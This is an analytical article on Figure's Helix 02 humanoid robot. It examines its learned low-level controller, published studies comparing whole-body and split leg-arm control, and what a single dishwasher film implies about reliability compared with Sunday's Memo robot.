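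Figure also claims that one tracker can replace separately designed rewards for walking, turning, crouching and reaching. Nvidia's comparison of its SONIC tracker with OpenHomie, a controller built specifically for walking, partly supports this. In simulation, at commanded speeds of up to 5 metres a second, SONIC stayed upright in 197 of 200 runs and OpenHomie in 86. But OpenHomie's survival rate fell sharply only above about 2 metres a second, which is faster than a robot should move when carrying plates. The result suggests that a general tracker need not be worse at walking, but it doesn't show that one is better in a kitchen.

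The count of 109,504 discarded lines of code is the least informative of Figure's four numbers. Figure's *Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning* had already introduced a learned walking controller for Figure 02 in 2025, so either much of the discarded code did something other than walking, or the count includes code that Figure had already stopped using. A learned controller also needs ordinary software around it. SONIC's includes a start-up routine that moves the robot slowly into a standing pose and a check that stops the robot if any joint moves too fast. Although the count shows how much code the engineers no longer maintain, it doesn't measure how much better the robot moves, and Figure has not compared S0 with the controller it replaced.

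### From simulation to a real robot

Luo and colleagues trained SONIC with extensive domain randomisation. They varied the friction coefficient between foot and floor from 0.3 to 1.6, shifted the centre of mass of the robot's base by up to 7.5 cm forwards or backwards, and applied random pushes that changed the robot's speed by up to half a metre a second. They also added errors to the target motions. This would be useful in Helix 02, where the targets come from another neural network and are never perfectly smooth.

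Figure says it trained S0 with "extensive domain randomization" but gives no ranges. It described the training of its 2025 walking controller in more detail, and S0's may have been similar. Thousands of simulated robots with varied motor behaviour walked on different terrains and dealt with trips, slips and shoves. On the real robot, a separate torque controller ran beneath the policy about a thousand times a second and compensated for errors in how the simulation modelled the motors. If S0 kept this arrangement, its commands still pass through conventional feedback control before they reach the motors. Figure showed ten robots walking with the same network and no individual adjustments, which is decent evidence that the method works despite small differences between robots.

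Nvidia's results show roughly how much performance is lost in the transfer. Just moving SONIC to a second physics simulator raised its failure rate on unfamiliar movements from 0.4% to 1.5%. On a real G1, it completed 123 of 124 motions, each tried once. The average position error rose only from 22 to 26 mm, but the error at the feet rose from 29 to 54 mm, which suggests that contact between soles and floor is harder to simulate than arms moving through air.

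One failure in 124 is a good result for a research robot but perhaps not for a long household task. At that rate, a robot would complete 61 movements in a row, the number of actions in the dishwasher film, in about 61% of attempts. Because only one failure was recorded, SONIC's true failure rate could be anywhere from close to zero to about 4%. Household movements are gentler than much of what Nvidia recorded, so S0 may well do better. Figure could check this by counting S0's failures.

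A tracker that follows empty-handed motions well may still let the robot's arm sag under a load. Amadio and Mingo Hoffman hung weights on a G1's hand while its arm held a fixed pose. With 4 kg, the elbow moved 15.5 degrees out of position. With a second controller, trained with random forces on the simulated hands, it moved only 6.6 degrees, and that controller also held 6 kg. The researchers ran the test once for each controller. The two had performed almost equally well in simulation without loads, so an ordinary tracking score would not have shown the difference. Figure does not say whether it trained S0 with forces on the hands. Its robot carries stacks of dishes in the film, but The Decoder notes that the dishes are plastic.

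Simulation can also understate the strain on the hardware. Amadio and Mingo Hoffman tried stiffer settings for the spring rule at each joint. In simulation, tracking was about as accurate and peak torque rose by 13%. When the real robot crouched, peak torque rose by 38%, from 54.5 to 75.2 newton metres, and the ankles wobbled visibly. They compared only one crouching motion, but a company that wants its robots to last for years in people's homes would have to check every joint for effects like this.

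### The drawer and the dishwasher door

In the dishwasher film, Figure's robot pushes a drawer shut with its hip while its hands are full, and lifts the dishwasher door with its foot. Both movements look strikingly human. Figure says the 1,000 hours of training went into S0, which controls how the robot moves. The choice to use the hip or the foot could not have come from S0. Tangermann was therefore partly right when he took the movements as a sign that Helix 02 relies on motion-capture data and attributed the robot's skill with the dishwasher to those 1,000 hours.

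This is because S0 had no camera images. In *Ramping Figure 03 Production*, an undated account of its factory, Figure later wrote that S0 had until then been "blind to the world in front of it". S0 could not detect whether a drawer was open or closed, or whether there was one at all. S1 had the images, so it must have sent the targets that swung the hip towards the drawer at the right moment.

S0 still had to keep the robot balanced. To lift a door with one foot, the robot has to stand on the other while the door pushes back. Human recordings include many examples of people shifting their weight before they raise a leg, and training with random pushes would help S0 handle contact forces. The largest forward or sideways push in SONIC's training changed the robot's speed by half a metre a second, which corresponds to an impulse of about 30 newton-seconds for a robot of Figure 03's weight. Pressing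 on a drawer with 20 newtons for half a second produces 10 newton-seconds. If Figure trained S0 with pushes of similar size to SONIC's, the drawer would have been a fairly mild disturbance.

Recorded motion alone would not have taught S0 to close drawers with its hips. Even if someone in the data did this, retargeting keeps the body's movement but normally leaves out the furniture, so the simulated robot would have practised the hip swing without a drawer to push. Some reward functions even discourage contact. SONIC's, for example, applies a small penalty whenever a part of the robot other than its wrists or ankles touches something. A controller trained this way can still carry out a hip bump on request, but its training doesn't reward it for doing so.

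Figure has not described the training demonstrations for the kitchen task, and published systems that teach robots similar skills get their examples in different ways, so the source of S1's training examples for these movements is unknown.

Teleoperation is the best documented. Luo and colleagues connected SONIC to a vision-language-action model and taught it to open a rubbish bin by stepping on the pedal, a task similar to lifting a dishwasher door with a foot. An operator with a virtual-reality headset, hand controllers and ankle trackers recorded 200 demonstrations. The robot succeeded in 7 of 10 trials. In a harder version, it had to pick up a can, walk to the bin, open the lid with its foot and throw the can in, and it succeeded in 6 of 10 trials. The robot used its foot because the operator had chosen to do so in the demonstrations, while the underlying tracker had learned from general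 motion capture.

These experiments also show that the form of the commands sent between layers matters. In the successful runs, the upper model sent SONIC a compressed code that SONIC had developed during its training. When the upper model sent explicit human body poses instead, the pedal task succeeded in only 2 of 10 trials and the longer task in none. S1 also sends S0 explicit targets, but they are for the robot's own joints, so they don't have to be translated from a human body. Ten trials per task are too few to measure the gap precisely.

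Human recordings can be more useful if a model first learns to predict them. In *CHAMP*, Han, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language model on about 2,298 hours of human and robot motion to predict the next second of body and hand movement. They then trained a second network, on 254.5 hours of robot recordings, to turn the model's internal features into commands for SONIC. They still used teleoperated demonstrations to teach each task. The resulting system succeeded in 91.4% of trials across seven tasks on a real G1.

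Some groups have tried to train robots without teleoperation. *λ₀* (2026) describes one such system, ZeroWBC, which generates a whole-body movement from a first-person image and an instruction. Figure has an interest in the same approach because filming people is cheaper than operating robots. According to TIME's *The Robot in Your Kitchen*, the company employed "pilots" to film themselves doing chores, and Adcock said that Helix had learned to fold towels from 80 hours of video. If a pilot closed drawers with a hip whenever their hands were full, S1 could have learned to do the same from the video.

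In Figure's later bedroom film, a robot pushes an office chair under a desk using its stance and body weight. Figure says that Helix 02 learned this "just by adding new data", with no changes to the core algorithm. It's unclear whether the new data was used to train S1, S0 or both.

Someone most likely demonstrated the hip and foot movements as part of the dishwasher task, since a policy trained by imitation is unlikely to have developed two such useful movements on its own. The demonstrator could have controlled the robot or done the chore themselves. Either would fit Figure's September 2026 disclosure that Helix 02's data came from the places where the robot would work.

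Figure has since given S0 access to the head cameras. The new version builds a three-dimensional model of the surroundings from their images and, Figure says, climbs real stairs after training only on simulated ones. Before that, stairs had required hand-tuned mode changes and an operator's help. With camera images, S0 can adjust a step to the edge of a stair itself, which in January would have been entirely S1's job. In August 2026, Adcock released a video of a Figure 03 climbing a short ladder, but Figure again gave no success rate, as TechRepublic's *Figure 03 Humanoid Robot Climbs Ladder Autonomously in New Demo* (2026) pointed out.

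## Experiments on controlling legs and arms with one policy

S0 follows the whole-body postures that S1 commands, including ones that use a foot or hip in place of a hand. In many other humanoid systems, the upper policy moves the arms and sends the legs only walking commands. Research groups have compared the two approaches since late 2025, with mixed results. Controlling every joint clearly helps when a task uses the legs for more than walking, but the advantage is small or uncertain for ordinary fetching and placing.

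### Holding a pan at arm's length

Suppose a robot of Figure 03's weight, 61 kg, holds a 2 kg pan 0.6 m in front of its own centre of mass. The combined centre of mass moves forward by

shift = (2 × 0.6) / (61 + 2) = 0.019 m

or about 2 cm. The robot won't fall, because its feet are much longer than that. But it has less room to absorb a further disturbance, so it might lean back from the ankles to compensate. If its centre of mass is 0.9 m above the floor, it has to lean by about 1.2 degrees. The lean also carries the pan backwards. At a height of one metre, the pan moves 2.1 cm, about twice the error that a dishwasher rack allows.

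The arm can reach 2.1 cm further to make up for this, which shifts the centre of mass by another 0.7 mm and requires a much smaller lean. After two or three such corrections, the remaining error is negligible. Separate controllers for the arms and legs can therefore handle a standing reach, as long as they have time to settle. During walking, each step disturbs the arms again before they have settled. A single policy could start leaning while the arm is still extending, if its training demonstrations contain that coordination.

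### Three ways to divide the work

In the traditional split design, walking and handling controllers take turns. This design relies on a state machine, which is a list of modes, each with a condition for moving to the next. To fetch a cup, the robot might walk until it is within 5 cm of a chosen spot, stop, wait for its trunk to stop swaying, reach until its fingers surround the cup, and grasp. It starts walking again once the grip force passes a threshold.

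Engineers have to choose all these conditions, and a robot can meet one without being ready for the next step. For example, it might stop 4 cm from the chosen spot and slightly turned, which counts as arriving but leaves the cup just out of reach. *WholeBodyVLA* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a basic weakness of the design. Errors build up from stage to stage, and the robot often finishes walking in a position that makes the next grasp harder.

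An intermediate design has no state machine. One policy runs all the time and outputs arm movements together with a walking speed and direction, which a separate controller turns into steps. The policy can shift the robot's position during a reach, but it can use the legs only for walking and crouching.

Four months before Helix 02, Figure's Project Go-Big showed that one network could produce outputs for both walking and handling objects. Figure said that this new version of Helix removed the need for separate systems, but it reported no results for a task that combined walking with handling. Go-Big therefore did not show how well one network could coordinate them.

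Helix 02 uses the full-joint design, in which the policy sets a target for every joint and a low-level controller, such as S0, follows the targets.

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built both of the newer designs for the Unitree G1 in *OpenHLM*. In the intermediate design, the policy outputs 21 numbers: targets for 14 arm joints and 3 waist joints, a body height, and speeds for walking forwards, moving sideways and turning. The policy controls the legs only through the body height and the three speeds. In the full-joint design, the policy outputs 32 numbers, including a target for each of the 12 leg joints.

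### The most direct comparison

Hu and colleagues compared the designs on three tasks. In the first, the robot had to walk to a table, pick up a cola can, turn to put it on a mouse pad and walk back. In the second, it had to move a cup from an upper shelf to a lower one. In the third, it had to throw a bottle into a bin with a pedal-operated lid.

For each design, operators recorded 40 demonstrations of every task the design could perform. The researchers then trained a vision-language-action model on the recordings and gave it five trials per task. They awarded points for completing parts of a task, such as picking up the correct object, and reported the percentage of available points as "task progress". A robot that did everything right except put the can down beside the mouse pad would score 67%.

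| Task | Intermediate design | Full-joint design |
|---|---|---|
| Cola can to mouse pad | 66.7% progress, 36.7 seconds, 42.3 steps | 86.7% progress, 40.2 seconds, 12.0 steps |
| Cup to lower shelf | 93.3% progress, 33.6 seconds, 38.4 steps | 80.0% progress, 41.8 seconds, 10.5 steps |
| Bottle into pedal bin | Not possible | 85.0% progress, 29.7 seconds, 10.3 steps |

The pedal bin is the clearest result. The intermediate design has no command for pressing down with a foot, so more data or a better policy would not have helped. The full-joint system also learned to put a toy bear in a drawer and push the drawer shut with its right leg, much as Figure's robot uses its hip. This was one of eight tasks on which a single policy averaged 89% progress.

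The two designs scored almost the same on the two tasks that both could perform. Each design attempted each task five times, with three points available per trial. The full-joint design earned 25 of 30 points and the intermediate design earned 24, and each did better on one task. With so few trials, chance could easily explain the gap on either task.

The intermediate design was also slightly faster on both tasks, even though its robot took about three and a half times as many steps. Those short steps made the robot rock more than twice as much during the demonstrations as it did under full-joint control, according to motion sensors. Hu and colleagues also noticed far fewer hardware failures with the full-joint design, although they gave no count. Smoother walking would matter to a household robot carrying a stack of plates.

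But the two designs also used different low-level controllers for the legs. The intermediate design used a walking controller from Nvidia's GR00T project, while the full-joint design used SONIC, the motion tracker whose training resembles S0's. The extra steps and rocking could come from the walking controller itself rather than from sending it only speeds.

The researchers tested a third interface, in which the operator controlled the robot's head and wrists through a virtual-reality headset and a motion planner computed the leg movements. The resulting policy often stalled in front of the can, reached only 40% progress on that task and could not do the other two. So besides coordinated whole-body movement, the policy needs a way to specify what the legs should do.

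Another test in the same study supports Figure's choice to have S1 output joint targets. Across four tasks, a policy that output joint targets reached 88% progress, while one that output human poses reached 75%. Human poses are probably harder to learn because each takes 81 numbers, compared with 32 for the joint targets. With human poses, the robot sometimes raised its heel without lifting its toes far enough to press the pedal, a mistake that never occurred in the demonstrations.

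### The cost of whole-body demonstrations

A policy that controls every joint needs examples of what every joint should do, and these take longer to record. In Hu and colleagues' study, recording 40 whole-body demonstrations of a task took 21 minutes on average, compared with 13 minutes when the robot kept its feet planted and only handled objects. These times exclude scene resets and pauses for overheating, both of which took much longer when the robot had to walk.

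The researchers found they could avoid much of this work by recording demonstrations of new tasks with the feet planted, without any walking. A policy trained on whole-body demonstrations of eight tasks reached 33% progress on four others. Adding feet-planted demonstrations of those four raised this to 87%, close to the 94% reached with whole-body demonstrations of all twelve.

They also tried recording demonstrations without a robot. A person wearing trackers on the pelvis and feet handled objects with two hand-held grippers, and 40 demonstrations took only seven minutes. These recordings worked about as well as the feet-planted ones when the new task reused familiar movements with different objects, but they failed to teach the robot to pour, which required a tilting movement missing from the whole-body data.

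This is encouraging for Figure, which has called data its main bottleneck. If the same reduction in data applies to Helix 02, a robot that can already walk to a counter and bend down may need only demonstrations of handling objects to learn many new chores.

### Comparisons between complete systems

The largest reported advantages for full-joint control come from comparisons between complete systems, which differ in much more than how they control the legs.

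Hu and colleagues compared their system with two earlier models for humanoids, Nvidia's GR00T N1.6 and an open model called Ψ0. Both leave the legs to a separate walking controller. The robot had to pick up one named fruit from a low coffee table and another from a higher table, then carry both to a tall shelf and put them in separate containers. Each system learned from 120 whole-body demonstrations, about 2.7 hours in total. The full-joint system reached 97.5% progress, compared with 57.5% for GR00T N1.6 and 48.8% for Ψ0. Another version of the full-joint system, trained on 36 whole-body demonstrations and 84 recorded with the hand-held grippers, still reached 87.5%.

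Most of the failures that the researchers describe had little to do with the legs, so the 40-point lead is weaker support for full-joint control than it appears. Both competitors were poor at grasping and tended to repeat a stock arm movement instead of reaching for the fruit named in the instruction. The only walking problem mentioned is that Ψ0 stopped short of the tall shelf.

Earlier training may explain much of the difference in grasping. Hu and colleagues started from π0.5, a model already trained to handle objects with robot arms on fixed and wheeled bases. When they replaced it with a vision-language model that had the same architecture but no earlier training on robots, progress across four tasks fell from 91% to 60%. Starting from random parameters lowered it to 42%. All three versions controlled every joint. The version based on the vision-language model rarely recovered after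 missing an object, whereas the one based on π0.5 detected the miss and tried again.

In *ω-0*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report a similar gap on 11 household tasks, such as dropping an apple into a drawer and closing the drawer with a knee. In ten trials of each task, their whole-body model succeeded 79.1% of the time using only the robot's own camera, and Ψ0 succeeded 44.5% of the time. Unlike Ψ0, the new model also learned to predict how the scene would look a moment later. Without this prediction, its success rate dropped to 64.5%, so perhaps 15 of the 35 points came from the prediction rather than from using whole-body control instead of separate leg control.

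In *MotionWAM*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested a model that also uses video prediction. It succeeded in 76.1% of trials on nine real tasks, with 20 trials per task, compared with 43.9% for the best competitor, GR00T N1.7. The researchers attribute this lead partly to foot and torso movements that a system with separate leg control can't produce. Their experiment doesn't support that explanation, because they trained all the competitors to use the same whole-body commands.

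The experiment is more useful for showing how much depends on the policy. With the same commands, SONIC controller and demonstrations as the winning model, π0.5 succeeded in less than 20% of trials. Even the winning model scored in only 60% of its attempts to kick a football into a goal. Access to every joint makes such a task possible, but the policy still has to learn how to do it.

### Changing the leg controller

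Jiang and colleagues instead kept a separate leg controller and tried to make it better suited to handling objects. Most walking controllers learn to follow a continuously varying speed, which works well for travelling but less well for stopping in exactly the right place. Their controller takes simpler commands from the policy, which sends −1, 0 or 1 for each of three movements (forwards or backwards, sideways, and turning) and a body height. The controller learned to start and stop cleanly on these commands, and to keep its balance while recorded arm movements disturbed it.

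They tested the system on an AgiBot X2, another Chinese humanoid. The robot had to put a bag into a carton, load a box onto a cart, and push a 50 kg cart. Each task had two stages, and the robot got 25 attempts at each task, for 150 stages in total. It completed 117 of them, or 78%. With a conventional leg controller that follows speed commands, it completed 81, or 54%. Of the 36 additional failures, 33 were in the second stage of a task, which involved most of the walking. The robot stumbled, drifted off its path or turned when it should have gone straight.

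A better leg controller therefore added 24 percentage points, even though the policy never controlled the leg joints directly. This makes comparisons between complete systems harder to interpret, because an experiment that pairs full-joint control with a better low-level controller than the intermediate design has will exaggerate the benefit of full-joint control.

Training data made an even larger difference. Jiang and colleagues first trained their policy on video, including first-person recordings of people walking up to objects, turning and squatting. Without this video training, the robot completed only 39.3% of the stages. In a separate test with new starting positions, policies trained on at least half of the human video needed only 25 robot demonstrations to match the results of other policies with 200. Figure had the same idea in Project Go-Big, and these results are independent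 evidence that human video can teach a robot how to approach an object.

Simulation allows many more trials. Li, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *WholeBodyWAM*, fine-tuned one model separately for three low-level controllers. SONIC received targets for the leg joints, while AMO and Nvidia's GEAR controller received walking speeds, body height and trunk angles. The average success rate was 89.2%, and each controller's rate was typically within about three percentage points of it. The six tasks involved walking, bending, grasping and passing objects between hands, and none used a foot as a tool. For such tasks, sending walking speeds and posture targets seems to work nearly as well as sending leg joint targets.

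The model in these experiments produces arm movements and body commands as two separate streams, although one network generates both and each can influence the other. When the researchers combined the streams into one, the success rate fell from 91.9% to 80.8%. They attribute the difference to separate streams preserving what the model had already learned about moving arms. Figure has not said whether S1 treats all joints alike or has separate outputs for different parts of the body.

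*LocoManiLab* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested two policies with five controllers on ten simulated bathroom tasks. Each combination learned from 50 demonstrations of each task and attempted it 20 times. ALMI, which controls the legs through four movement commands, was the best controller for the GR00T N1.7 policy on single-skill tasks. It beat SONIC and two other controllers that follow whole-body movements.

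However, the successful runs with ALMI included more falls. The researchers counted a fall whenever the trunk dropped by more than 30 cm, so a deep crouch could count as one, and a robot could fall and still complete its task. SONIC used the least mechanical power with both policies, on both single-skill and multi-stage tasks, which would extend battery life and might reduce wear. Success rates alone don't show these differences, which matter to people who have a 61 kg robot working near them in a kitchen.

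### Are separate controllers slow and brittle?

Figure directs this criticism at the traditional split design. Most of the published comparisons instead test the intermediate design, in which the controllers don't take turns. Jiang and colleagues, however, included a modular pipeline with assisted navigation, and it did better than Figure's description suggests.

| Stage (25 attempts each) | Modular pipeline | WholeBodyVLA |
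|---|---|---|
| Grasp the bag | 22 | 23 |
| Sidestep, squat and place the bag | 12 | 13 |
| Squat and grasp the box | 9 | 19 |
| Rise and turn with the box | 9 | 17 |
| Grab the cart handle | 22 | 23 |
| Push the cart | 22 | 22 |
| All stages | 96 of 150 (64%) | 117 of 150 (78%) |

The modular pipeline beat two systems in which a single policy controlled the arms and directed the legs. One, based on GR00T N1.5, completed 42.0% of the stages, and the other, based on OpenVLA-OFT, completed 56.7%. Both used the improved leg controller. Replacing a state machine with a single policy can evidently make a robot less reliable if the policy isn't good enough.

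WholeBodyVLA did better than the modular pipeline, almost entirely because of the box task. On the other two tasks combined, WholeBodyVLA completed 81 of 100 stages and the modular pipeline completed 78. On the box task, WholeBodyVLA completed 36 of 50 and the modular pipeline 18, a gap too large to attribute to chance. When a robot squats to grasp a box, its legs determine where its hands end up, so this result fits Figure's argument that arms and legs need to work together.

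It fits less well with the idea that handoffs are the weak point. The modular pipeline failed mostly while squatting and grasping. The counts suggest that a run had to pass the first stage to reach the second. If so, every run that got hold of the box also stood up and turned with it, and every run that grabbed the cart handle also pushed the cart. In the bag task, both systems lost ten runs between the first stage and the second.

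None of these studies compared the speed of a state machine with that of full-joint control, so the evidence on speed is even weaker. If a robot had to stand still for one second before 30 of the 61 actions in the dishwasher film, the four-minute task would take half a minute longer. But the intermediate design also avoids such pauses, and it finished sooner than the full-joint design in Hu and colleagues' trials. Figure has not published a speed comparison between Helix 02 and an alternative.

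A policy that controls the whole body can also do poorly on new tasks, in new rooms, and when it must combine skills. Wang and colleagues trained twelve policies to control a simulated humanoid through SONIC and tested them on 234 household tasks. The best overall, Xiaomi's XR-1, succeeded in 80.2% of trials on tasks from its training, 25.2% on new tasks in familiar rooms, and 8.2% on new tasks in new rooms. On familiar tasks, GR00T N1.7 succeeded in 82.3% of trials that required one skill but only 54.1% of those that combined several.

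Helix 02 also has a separate low-level controller, S0, which does the same job as SONIC in the research systems. Hu and colleagues cite Helix 02 as an example of this two-level design. Figure's objection therefore makes sense only for controllers that take turns, which S0 and S1 do not.

Even in this arrangement, S1 might choose sensible targets that S0 fails to follow accurately, just as the conventional leg controller on the AgiBot X2 failed to follow sensible walking commands.

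## The dishwasher film: one recorded run

The dishwasher film is the best public evidence that the three layers of Helix 02 can work together on a real robot for minutes at a time. It shows a robot finishing a long household job once. Figure hasn't published a success rate or said how many attempts the film took, so viewers can only estimate the robot's reliability by calculation.

### The run in order

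The dishwasher starts closed and full of clean dishes. The robot walks up to it, opens it and pulls out a rack. It takes out the dishes, carries them across the kitchen and puts them away in upper cabinets and drawers, as Tangermann describes. Then it loads the machine with dirty dishes and starts it. Figure counts 61 actions in about four minutes, but doesn't list them or explain where one action ends and the next begins.

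The robot has to bend for some dishes and raise its arms for others, walking in between. In a standard American kitchen, the lower rack of a dishwasher is below knee height and the upper cabinets begin about 1.4 metres above the floor. The robot also passes objects from hand to hand and stacks them. Stacking saves trips, but a stack is easier to drop than a single cup.

Twice, when it has no hand free, the robot uses another part of its body. It bumps a drawer shut with its hip and raises the dishwasher door with a foot. It probably learned these movements from demonstrations of the chore. The door hinges at the bottom and folds down flat, so the foot has to push it up from below. The written accounts don't give the exact time of the foot movement. Since the robot's hands are full beside an open dishwasher, it is probably taking clean dishes away, which would put the movement in the first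 half of the run.

Figure lists "implicit error recovery" among the abilities the film demonstrates. "Implicit" presumably means that the policy corrects mistakes as part of its normal behaviour, without a separate routine. Figure doesn't point to a moment when the robot does this. Tangermann, Ngo and The Decoder don't mention any drops or failed grasps either, so any errors in the released take were probably small.

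Figure's announcement did not make clear whether the network chose the order of the actions or a person had written it down in advance. Diamandis (2026), in *The Humanoid Takeover*, interviewed Adcock less than three weeks after the film came out. According to an automated summary of the interview, Adcock said that the network itself decides to pull out the rack, take the water cups and leave the coffee cups, and there was no pre-programmed sequence. Adcock is not a neutral source, but if this is accurate, it rules out a fixed list of movements. It does not rule out an instruction that named the water cups, which would lead to the same choice.

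### No resets and no human intervention

"No resets" means nobody stopped the run to put the robot or a dish back in position. "No human intervention" means nobody helped the robot, and Figure adds that nobody controlled it remotely. The robot used only its own sensors, so it didn't depend on tracking cameras around the room to locate the dishes.

These claims cover only the four minutes of the run. They would still be true if a film crew had chosen dishes that the robot grips well, left gaps between them in the racks, cleared the floor and started again whenever a take went wrong. Figure also trained Helix 02 on data from the places where the robot would work, so the training data may well include this kitchen.

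### Dishwasher loading in 2025

Figure had already shown a robot loading a dishwasher in early September 2025, as Tao (2025) reported on 4 September in *After doing the laundry, Figure AI humanoid robot loads the dishwasher*. The robot was a Figure 02, or "F.02" in a company post quoted by Dorn in *Humanoid Robot Autonomously Loads Dishes Into a Dishwasher Without Breaking Anything*. The first Helix didn't control the legs, so the dishes and racks both had to be within reach of where the robot stood.

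According to Figure, the robot separated plates from a stack and loaded them in order. It picked up a glass with one hand, turned it, and placed it with the other. It also coped with messy starting arrangements and recovered from failed grasps and collisions. Figure said this took only new data and no new algorithms, but gave no success rate. Figure had already demonstrated the most precise part of the job, loading the racks, almost five months before Helix 02. The Helix 02 film added unloading, carrying and putting away dishes, and starting the machine, all in one run.

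An intermediate step came in October with a six-minute video in which a Figure 03 cleared dishes from a coffee table, rinsed them and loaded a dishwasher (Robotics and Automation News, 2025). The robot also worked at a reception desk and threw a ball for a dog, so the video was evidently a compilation and gives little idea of how long the robot could work without help.

TIME journalists had seen a Figure 03 in person in late September, when the magazine photographed it for a cover. TIME's *Robots Doing Dishes* (2025) reports that the robot could load a dishwasher, but a person had to start the wash and help if it dropped something. The robot also folded clothes and cleared clutter, but it "often struggled" even in a tightly controlled setting. When a towel fell out of the washing machine, the robot couldn't pick it up.

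TIME's report is better evidence of everyday performance than Figure's films, because the journalists also saw attempts that a company would normally cut. In the January film, four months after the photo shoot, the robot started the dishwasher itself and finished a much longer job without help. Part of this apparent rapid progress may come from the fact that Figure could choose which take to release, and the film doesn't show how much.

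### What one success implies

Suppose each action succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of completing all 61 is then p⁶¹, which falls quickly as p drops below 1.

| Reliability of each action | Chance of completing all 61 | Average number of attempts per complete run |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 94% | 1.1 |
| 99% | 54% | 1.8 |
| 95% | 4% | 23 |
| 90% | 0.16% | About 620 |
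| 80% | 0.0001% | About 800,000 |

Even one successful take is evidence against the lowest reliabilities in this table. If each attempt lasts ten minutes, including the time to put the dishes back, Figure would have needed about 15 years of continuous filming to get one complete run at 80% reliability per action. At 90%, it would have needed about 100 hours, which is possible but laborious. At 95%, it would have needed about four hours, or less if the crew stopped each attempt at the first failure. The film therefore suggests that the robot gets well over 90% of its actions right, at least in this kitchen.

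The film can't show whether the robot's success rate for each action is 95% or 99.9%, although an owner would notice the difference within days. If the robot did the dishes once a day, it would finish the job only about once every three weeks at 95%, whereas at 99.9% it would fail about once every two and a half weeks.

Recovery changes the calculation. Let q be the chance that an action goes wrong at first, and r the chance that the robot then puts it right. The reliability of each action becomes

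p = 1 − q(1 − r)

A robot that slips on 5% of its actions and never recovers finishes 4% of its runs. If it recovers from 80% of its slips, its success rate per action, p, rises to 1 − 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.99, and it finishes 54%. If it recovers from 90%, it finishes 74%. Each run would still contain about three slips on average. If each recovery took four seconds, that would add only about twelve seconds to the job.

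A take in which the robot makes and corrects several mistakes can be better evidence than a flawless one. A flawless take might come from a very accurate robot or a lucky run, whereas visible corrections show that the robot can deal with its own errors. Figure could have made a stronger case for "implicit error recovery" by pointing out when it happened.

Real failures are also linked. A plate that the robot loads crookedly can block the next one, and a smudged camera lens can cause failures throughout a run. Lasting causes like the smudged lens concentrate failures in a few bad runs, so for the same average reliability, the robot would complete more runs than the table suggests.

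Sunday Robotics, a rival Californian start-up with its own home robot, later counted 778 successes in 785 attempts (99.1%) to fold an item of clothing, 极客公园 reports. A robot that did 61 jobs in a row at that rate would complete them all 58% of the time. Folding a garment takes several movements, so each movement was probably even more reliable. The robot and the chore were different, but the result shows that current methods can achieve the reliability in the upper rows of the table.

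The research group Epoch AI grades robots on a task by success rate, failure modes, speed and transfer to new places. Of these, only speed is clear from the film. Sunday's *ACT-2 Preview* (2026) compares robot demonstrations to the Wright brothers' first flight, which lasted twelve seconds and proved that powered flight was possible decades before it became safe and common. The comparison suits Sunday, which was about to present reliability as its own strength, but it fairly describes what a single run can prove.

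### Was it the longest and most complex task?

In its best-known claim about the film, Figure says it believes the run was the "longest horizon, most complex task" that a humanoid robot had completed autonomously. Later in the same announcement, it calls the run "the most complex autonomous manipulation sequence demonstrated to date". The second claim is made without that hedge and covers all robots, not only humanoids.

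Ngo's headline stated as fact that the robot had completed the "longest fully autonomous task", although the article attributes the claim to Figure.

Sunday had made a very similar claim ten weeks earlier, on 19 November. Its *ACT-1* (2025), named after the model that controls the company's robot, Memo, describes "the most complex task ever done by a robot autonomously". Memo cleared a dining table, threw away the food waste, and loaded and operated the dishwasher. Min (2025) covered the announcement a few days later in *Meet Memo, a home robot that can grab wine glasses*.

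Sunday counted 68 interactions of 33 kinds, with 21 objects, over more than 130 feet of travel. At least one secondary web page credits a run with these numbers to Figure, but the numbers match Sunday's announcement, which predates Helix 02, so the run was Memo's.

| | Memo, November 2025 | Figure 03 with Helix 02, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Clear a table, throw away food waste, load and operate a dishwasher | Unload a dishwasher, put the dishes away, reload and start it |
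| Steps | 68 interactions | 61 actions |
| Distance | More than 130 feet (40 metres) | Not published |
| Duration | Not given in the announcement | Four minutes |
| Dishes | Wine glasses, ceramic plates, metal cutlery | Plastic |
| Moves on | Wheels | Legs |
| Success rate | Not published | Not published |

Memo's run has seven more steps, but the two companies may count differently. Sunday counts "dexterous interactions", which probably exclude travel. Figure counts "loco-manipulation actions", which might include walking. If so, the difference in handling steps is larger than seven.

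"Longest" must refer to more than time, because a Figure executive told TIME in 2025 that the company's robots could already run for "hours and hours". That discussion was about folding towels and handling packages, jobs that repeat a short cycle. In robotics, a task's horizon usually means the number of steps needed to reach the goal. By that measure, the dishwasher run is much longer than folding one towel, but it isn't clearly longer than Memo's.

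Figure's narrower claim depends on what counts as a humanoid. Memo has two arms but rolls on wheels, so if a humanoid needs legs, Memo's run doesn't contradict the claim. The difference matters because Memo can stop anywhere without having to balance, while Figure's robot could have fallen at any step with its hands full.

Memo's task was harder in other ways. Memo handled breakable dishes, including two wine glasses in one hand, and dealt with leftover food. Whether balancing is harder than handling fragile objects is a matter of judgement, so neither company can show that its task was the most complex.

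Sunday also tested Memo on part of the job in several unfamiliar Airbnb rentals, where it moved around tables, picked up cutlery and carried plates to the dishwasher. The model had not seen the homes' floor plans in training, though Sunday gave it a three-dimensional map of each one. Figure showed no comparable test of Helix 02 in January. Like Figure, Sunday didn't publish a success rate for its test, so viewers have little basis for judging either robot's reliability.

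Figure also claims, more specifically, that this was the first time a humanoid had demonstrated such long-horizon control of its whole body from camera images. Memo's run doesn't contradict this, because Memo has no legs. This claim is the easiest of Figure's to defend, but it is more about how the robot works than how much it can do.

### Plastic dishes

After Figure released the film, Tony Zhao asked why the company had shown its robot handling only plastic tableware. Zhao is the co-founder and chief executive of Sunday and one of the main researchers behind ALOHA, a system for teleoperating a pair of robot arms, and ACT, a widely used imitation learning method. Adcock replied with a video of a robot handling glassware, according to 极客公园.

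Zhao's question was a good one, although he was criticising a direct competitor and his own company's film had featured wine glasses and ceramic plates. A ceramic dinner plate can weigh four times as much as a plastic one, so a stack of them pulls harder on the robot's arms and moves its centre of mass further. Glass is also difficult for cameras because the background is visible through it. Figure wrote that the robot "walks while holding delicate objects", which overstates how delicate plastic dishes are.

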